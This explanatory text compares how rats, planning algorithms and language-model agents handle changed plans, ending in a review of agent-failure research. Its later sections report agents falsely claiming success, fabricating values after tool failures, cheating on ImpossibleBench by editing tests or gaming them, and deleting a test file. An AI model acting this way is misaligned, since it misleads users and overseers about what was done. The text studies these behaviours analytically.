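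Rats and people took very similar paths. Both groups' paths were most like those of the learner with a successor representation, but people's paths also shared some features with those of the learner that planned with a step-by-step map. This agrees with Momennejad's finding that people adapt to changed routes, though not perfectly. The comparison is weaker evidence about what is stored, because it shows only which of three simulated learners came closest, and a real animal might use a method that nobody simulated.

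The successor learner can cope with a barrier because it keeps learning as it moves. After bumping into a wall, it corrects its predictions for that spot, and on later runs the correction spreads back to places further from the wall. It therefore differs most clearly from a learner with a map soon after a change, before it has had many chances to try the new layout.

John Widloski and David Foster (2022) looked for such rerouting in the brain activity of rats. When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this *replay*. In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers in the absence of global place field remapping*, Widloski and Foster recorded replay in an arena where they moved both the barriers and the goal between sessions. Each time the barriers moved, the replayed paths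 took new routes towards the goal and mostly went around the barriers. The rats needed little experience of a new layout for this to happen.

Individual cells still fired in largely the same places while the rat was running. So the brain seems to have kept its representation of the places and changed which ones it linked in sequence, much as D* Lite keeps its grid and changes the moves between squares. This doesn't fit well with the idea that place cells themselves store a successor representation, because a new barrier changes which places a rat will go on to visit from much of the arena. But Widloski and Foster recorded the sequences without manipulating them, so replay might reflect paths the rat had recently taken or already chosen, rather than determine the route.

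### Which changes each store can absorb

On the robot's grid, a fixed list of moves, "right, right, right, right, right", won't get the robot to the goal if D2 is blocked or the goal moves.

D* Lite handles a blocked cell well because it stores a map alongside its distances, and blocking D2 leaves only three open cells further from the goal. But the stored distances all lead to one particular goal. If D2 is clear and the goal moves up one cell, from F2 to F1, all 18 distances are wrong.

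A successor representation has nearly the opposite strengths. If the reward moves to F1, the learner only has to update its stored rewards for F1 and F2, as long as its earlier wandering sometimes took it to F1. A learner that had always gone straight to F2 would have no prediction of ever reaching F1, so it couldn't tell which way to go. If D2 is blocked, the learner's predictions for A2, B2 and C2 are out of date until it has moved around the new layout or replayed what it knows about that layout.

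An agent with a map of single moves can account for either change by altering one or two entries, but it then has to search for a route again. Even a map fails if the rules for moving change everywhere at once, for instance if the floor ices over and any step might go the wrong way. The agent would then have to relearn every move, unless it had also stored the fact that ice makes floors slippery.

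## What language-model agents do when a plan fails

A *language-model agent* combines a language model with a program that carries out the actions the model writes, such as searching a website or editing a file, and returns the results. The agent keeps most of its plan as text, whereas a robot using D* Lite records a blocked cell by changing a few stored numbers. The model chooses each action based on its *context*, which is everything it receives at that point. This usually includes the user's instructions, any plan the model has written, and the results of earlier actions.

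The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, also affect what it does. They encode general knowledge, such as how restaurant bookings work, and some models plan a few words ahead internally, as the rhyming couplets showed. But the weights normally stay the same during a task. If the agent finds out that a restaurant is full tonight, it can use that fact later only if the fact stays in its context or the program saves it in a note.

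### A failed booking

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four at seven o'clock and then email the other guests. After two actions, the context contains:

1. the user's request;
2. the agent's plan, which is to find a table, book it and email the guests;
3. a search result showing a free table at seven;
4. an error from the booking tool, because someone else has just taken that table.

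The agent could now look for a table at eight, or ask the user. It could retry the booking, which would make sense if the error might be temporary. Or it could email the guests about a table it doesn't have, because that is the next step in its plan and the search result still shows the table as free.

The agent has access to the restaurant only through these entries. If a faulty tool had returned a confirmation, emailing the guests would have been reasonable, even though there was no table. If the tool had returned an error after a successful booking, the agent might have booked a second table.

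### Old information that stays in the context

When Shakey pushed a box into another room, its world model replaced the box's old location with the new one. A language-model agent's context often keeps both old and new information. The prompt in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), for instance, includes the current subgoal, the last action, and images of an earlier observation and the present one. Step numbers show which image is newer, but the language model still has to use the right one.

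*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that even frontier reasoning models can answer with an old value when the context also contains its replacement. In open models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect, probes could recover the new value while the model was answering with the old one, so the model had the right information but didn't use it. Tests on parts of two models, Qwen and Pythia, traced the error to *attention* giving too much weight to the old values. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the context affects the next word.

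Agents that save notes between sessions can also fail to act on updated information. In one set of hard tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the latest value reached the agent's context in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Searching for the most relevant notes doesn't solve this, because *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated note can be highly relevant. For example, a note that the user lives in Leeds is relevant to her request for a nearby restaurant even if she has moved to Bristol. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested 400 scenarios with outdated information and found that models often accept an old assumption when the user's question takes it for granted.

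### Error messages and wrong data

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with failures in the middle of a task, using 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Some failing tools returned an error message, and others returned data that looked normal but was wrong, such as the weather in Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. Each fault happened either once, so that trying again would work, or every time, so that the agent had to find another route or stop.

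Without faults, nine models that were recent in June 2026 completed between 42% and 77% of the tasks. With faults, their average success fell to between 17% and 31%. The table shows results for two of the models, with and without a warning that tools might fail.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | – | 71% | – |
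| Error message, once | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Error message, every time | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Wrong data, once | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Wrong data, every time | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 could evidently recover from a single error message, since the warning removed almost all of the loss. Without the warning, it often didn't try to recover. Wrong data caused much more trouble, even though the agents had the information they needed to notice it. Zhu and colleagues designed the data so that a reader could detect the problem by common sense.

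Part of the drop may have come from agents that kept going because they followed their ordinary instructions too literally. Those instructions told agents to complete every part of the task, and only the warning told them to stop and report a step that no tool could do. In tasks with a single route and a permanent error, stopping was the only correct response. Gemini succeeded in 9% of these tasks without the warning and 60% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 6% without it and 21% with it.

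*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates noticing a fault from recovering from it. In 1,920 trials with six models, agents reported a problem 91.3% of the time after an error message and 58.8% of the time after a wrong value. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials that had none. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the faulty trials, they detected about 88% of the error messages and only 44% of the wrong values. Asking them to check the result after every call didn't close the gap.

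### What agents do next

An agent can notice a fault and still respond badly. Zhu and colleagues describe one that recognised corrupted data but moved on to the next tool. Others kept calling a tool that had permanently failed, or gave up on one that would have worked on a second attempt. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, reasoning versions of models replanned more often than the ordinary versions but noticed fewer faults and recovered no more often.

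The effort agents waste on repeating failed steps is harder to measure. Zhu and colleagues use a *recovery cost*. If an agent succeeds using *c* tool calls after the fault, when *c*\* would have been enough, its recovery cost is 1 − *c*\*/*c*. Using eight calls where four would do gives 0.5. But every failed attempt gets a 1, whether the agent made twenty useless calls or gave up immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recovery cost of 0.92 for permanently wrong data mostly reflects its 6% success rate, so it isn't good evidence that the model kept repeating failed steps.

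Some disruptions come from outside the tools. *STT-Arena* (2026) contains 227 tasks in which something changes partway through and invalidates the agent's plan. Agents repeatedly acted on the old state, misunderstood what had changed, or did not check whether the new plan worked. A small model trained on examples without these errors, and then by reinforcement learning, did better on this benchmark than frontier models. This suggests that training can reduce the errors, though the small model was trained for this particular kind of test.

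An agent can also know about a change and respond too late. *REALM-Bench* (Geng and Chang, 2025) sets out eleven planning problems, several with disruptions such as road closures. In one, a family preparing Thanksgiving dinner learns at ten in the morning that the father's flight will land at four instead of one. Geng and Chang report that the language-model systems of the time didn't change the plan until one o'clock, the original landing time, and so wasted three hours. They describe this behaviour as typical but don't give a rate. The systems may have treated the scheduled arrival as the time to check the plan, but nobody tested this by moving the check.

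### Keeping to a budget when new wishes arrive

Sometimes the user changes the goal. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on 120 requests for travel plans. The models received some requirements at the start and others later, and had to revise their plans to meet them all. The table shows how often the final plan kept to the budget.

| When the model learned the budget | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
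|---|---|---|
| At the same time as everything else | 52% | 44% |
| At the start, with another wish added later | 47% | 45% |
| Last | 63% | 67% |

The models did best when the budget was the newest requirement. When they revised a plan to add a new preference, such as a type of hotel room, they pushed an affordable plan over budget more often than they brought an expensive one under it. The budget was still in the context, but a plan's total cost depends on every choice in it, so it is easy to break the budget while changing something else.

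In another 134 requests, the user added a wish that conflicted with the budget, but wanted it met only "if possible". GPT-4o broke the budget in 59% of cases and Llama in 61.9%. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models put the wrong requirement first. That may be right, but the models also broke the budget in 53% and 55% of plans in the middle row of the table, where they could have satisfied every requirement. Much of the problem may therefore be that they are bad at keeping to budgets in general. The two experiments used different requests, so we can't just subtract one figure from the other.

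These results come from old models that rewrote plans without carrying them out. They don't show how a current agent would behave after completing part of a plan, such as paying for a hotel.

### Reporting success after a failure

An agent's message to the user, like its other actions, depends on its context. If a booking fails but the context contains the plan to book a table and no clear sign of the failure, the agent may naturally finish with "Your table is booked."

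*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' final claims with the actual state of the simulated apps they were using. Among agents that explicitly signalled when they had finished, 75.8% of failures on a set of tasks called AppWorld involved a false claim of success. At that rate, an agent that failed 40 tasks out of 100 would wrongly claim success in about 30. Some agents had only read information from the apps but then reported that they had made the change. Language models that judged the results mistook failures for successes because they treated a confident closing message as evidence.

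*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool didn't return the value an agent needed, the agent invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly marked the failure. When it did, agents usually reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence to the instructions to name a failure state cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

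This supports a modest explanation of many false reports: the agent has to infer that something went wrong, fails to do so, and continues as if the step had worked. The explanation fits the AppWorld results less well, because an agent that never called the tool for changing a record could tell from its own list of actions, without an error message, that it hadn't made the change.

### Fixed plans and revised plans

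Rewriting the plan after every action can stop an agent from following an outdated one. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) uses one language model to write plans and another to carry them out on websites. Suppose the user wants to follow the top contributor to a software project. The planner doesn't have that person's name at the start, so it can only write "identify the top contributor and follow them". After the agent opens the list of contributors, the planner can add the name to the plan.

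On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, an agent built from further-trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B completed 72 tasks (43.63%) with a fixed plan and 89 (53.94%) with a plan revised after each action. The planner that revised its plans also had extra training on examples of revision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising. The experimenters also didn't disrupt the websites, and some of the improvement probably came from filling in details that no plan could have contained at the start, rather than from recovering after a failure.

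An agent can do worse with a bad plan than with no plan. An agent trained to work without a separate planner completed 36.97% of tasks, while a similar agent that followed plans from an untrained planner completed 23.63%. Erdogan and colleagues suggest that the poor plans confused the second agent.

Revising the plan after every action is slow, so one proposal is to let the agent decide when it needs a new plan. This is again the choice between bold and cautious agents, and here each check takes time because it requires running a language model.

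### A goal that cannot be reached

An agent can also face a task that no honest plan can complete. Programmers often check code with *unit tests*, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, if the description asks for a function that doubles a number, a test might require it to turn 2 into 5. They told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. In the strictest instructions, they also told agents to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

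An agent that follows the description fails the tests, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating. Agents passed either by changing the tests or by writing code that satisfied them but did not follow the description.

When tasks from real software projects had contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%, even under strict instructions. When the experimenters instead changed just one expected value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software-project tasks but on only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming problems. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe current ones.

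Instructions sometimes made a large difference. On short problems with contradictory tests, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On the software projects, it reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting agents hand the problem to a person and end the task worked better on these projects, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

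### Was the agent pursuing the task or the tests?

In ordinary programming tasks, correct code passes the tests, so we can't tell from an agent's success whether it is trying to write correct code or to pass the tests. ImpossibleBench makes these goals conflict, and the obvious interpretation is that an agent that cheats is trying to pass the tests.

The agent might instead have misunderstood what the user wanted. Tests are more exact than written descriptions, and programmers sometimes treat them as the better statement of what the code should do. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 said its code was meant to keep an older feature working. Zhong and colleagues say they can't tell whether this was an invented excuse or a real misunderstanding. But on the short problems, where the loosest instructions told agents to pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when that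 request was removed, so they weren't simply obeying an explicit order to pass.

Changing a test is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because the instructions forbade it, but it doesn't always show that the agent has abandoned the task. In another example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a test with the wrong expected result and corrected it. This broke a rule, but the corrected test matched the code's original purpose. The cheating rate includes both this kind of edit and code written to pass a test without solving the task, although the two suggest quite different goals.

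When GPT-5 had the option to hand over the problem, it usually did so or at least stopped cheating. This is also evidence against a fixed goal of passing tests at any cost, since an agent with that goal would have had no reason to hand the problem over. In the main experiment, agents had to continue for a set number of turns and kept receiving reports of failed tests. Perhaps they were trying to end the task in an accepted way, and passing the tests was the only one available. An experimenter could check this by offering an exit that ended the task but openly counted as a failure.

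On any of these readings, a sentence in the context can greatly change which result the agent works towards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training has given it one settled goal for all programming tasks. Training matters too, since the same option had a smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Agents also cheat when the task is possible. Zhong and colleagues had other language models look for cheating in attempts at the original, solvable tasks, then read some of the flagged attempts themselves and found that most did involve cheating.

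### Reports from ordinary use

Everything so far comes from tests that researchers designed. Zhong and colleagues also cite a complaint from a developer whose coding assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". If the developer's account is accurate, this kind of behavior also happens outside a laboratory. One complaint doesn't show how often, and people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about an agent that stopped and asked for help. We also don't know exactly what instructions the assistant had or what else was in its context.

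*Fabrication After Tool Failure* comes closer to ordinary use by testing instructions from software that companies use to build agents, though the tool failures were still staged. Every set of instructions it tested led to some fabrication, and none of the nine sets it audited covered what an agent should do when a tool failed.

Benchmarks can show what changes an agent's behaviour, because the experimenter can alter the fault or the instructions and keep the rest the same, but they don't measure how often a deployed agent will meet a fault. If one task in a hundred contained a fault like those Zhu and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall success rate would fall only from 77% to about 76.5%. If instead each tool call had a 1% chance of failing, an agent that made 50 calls per task would meet at least one failure in about 39% of its tasks.
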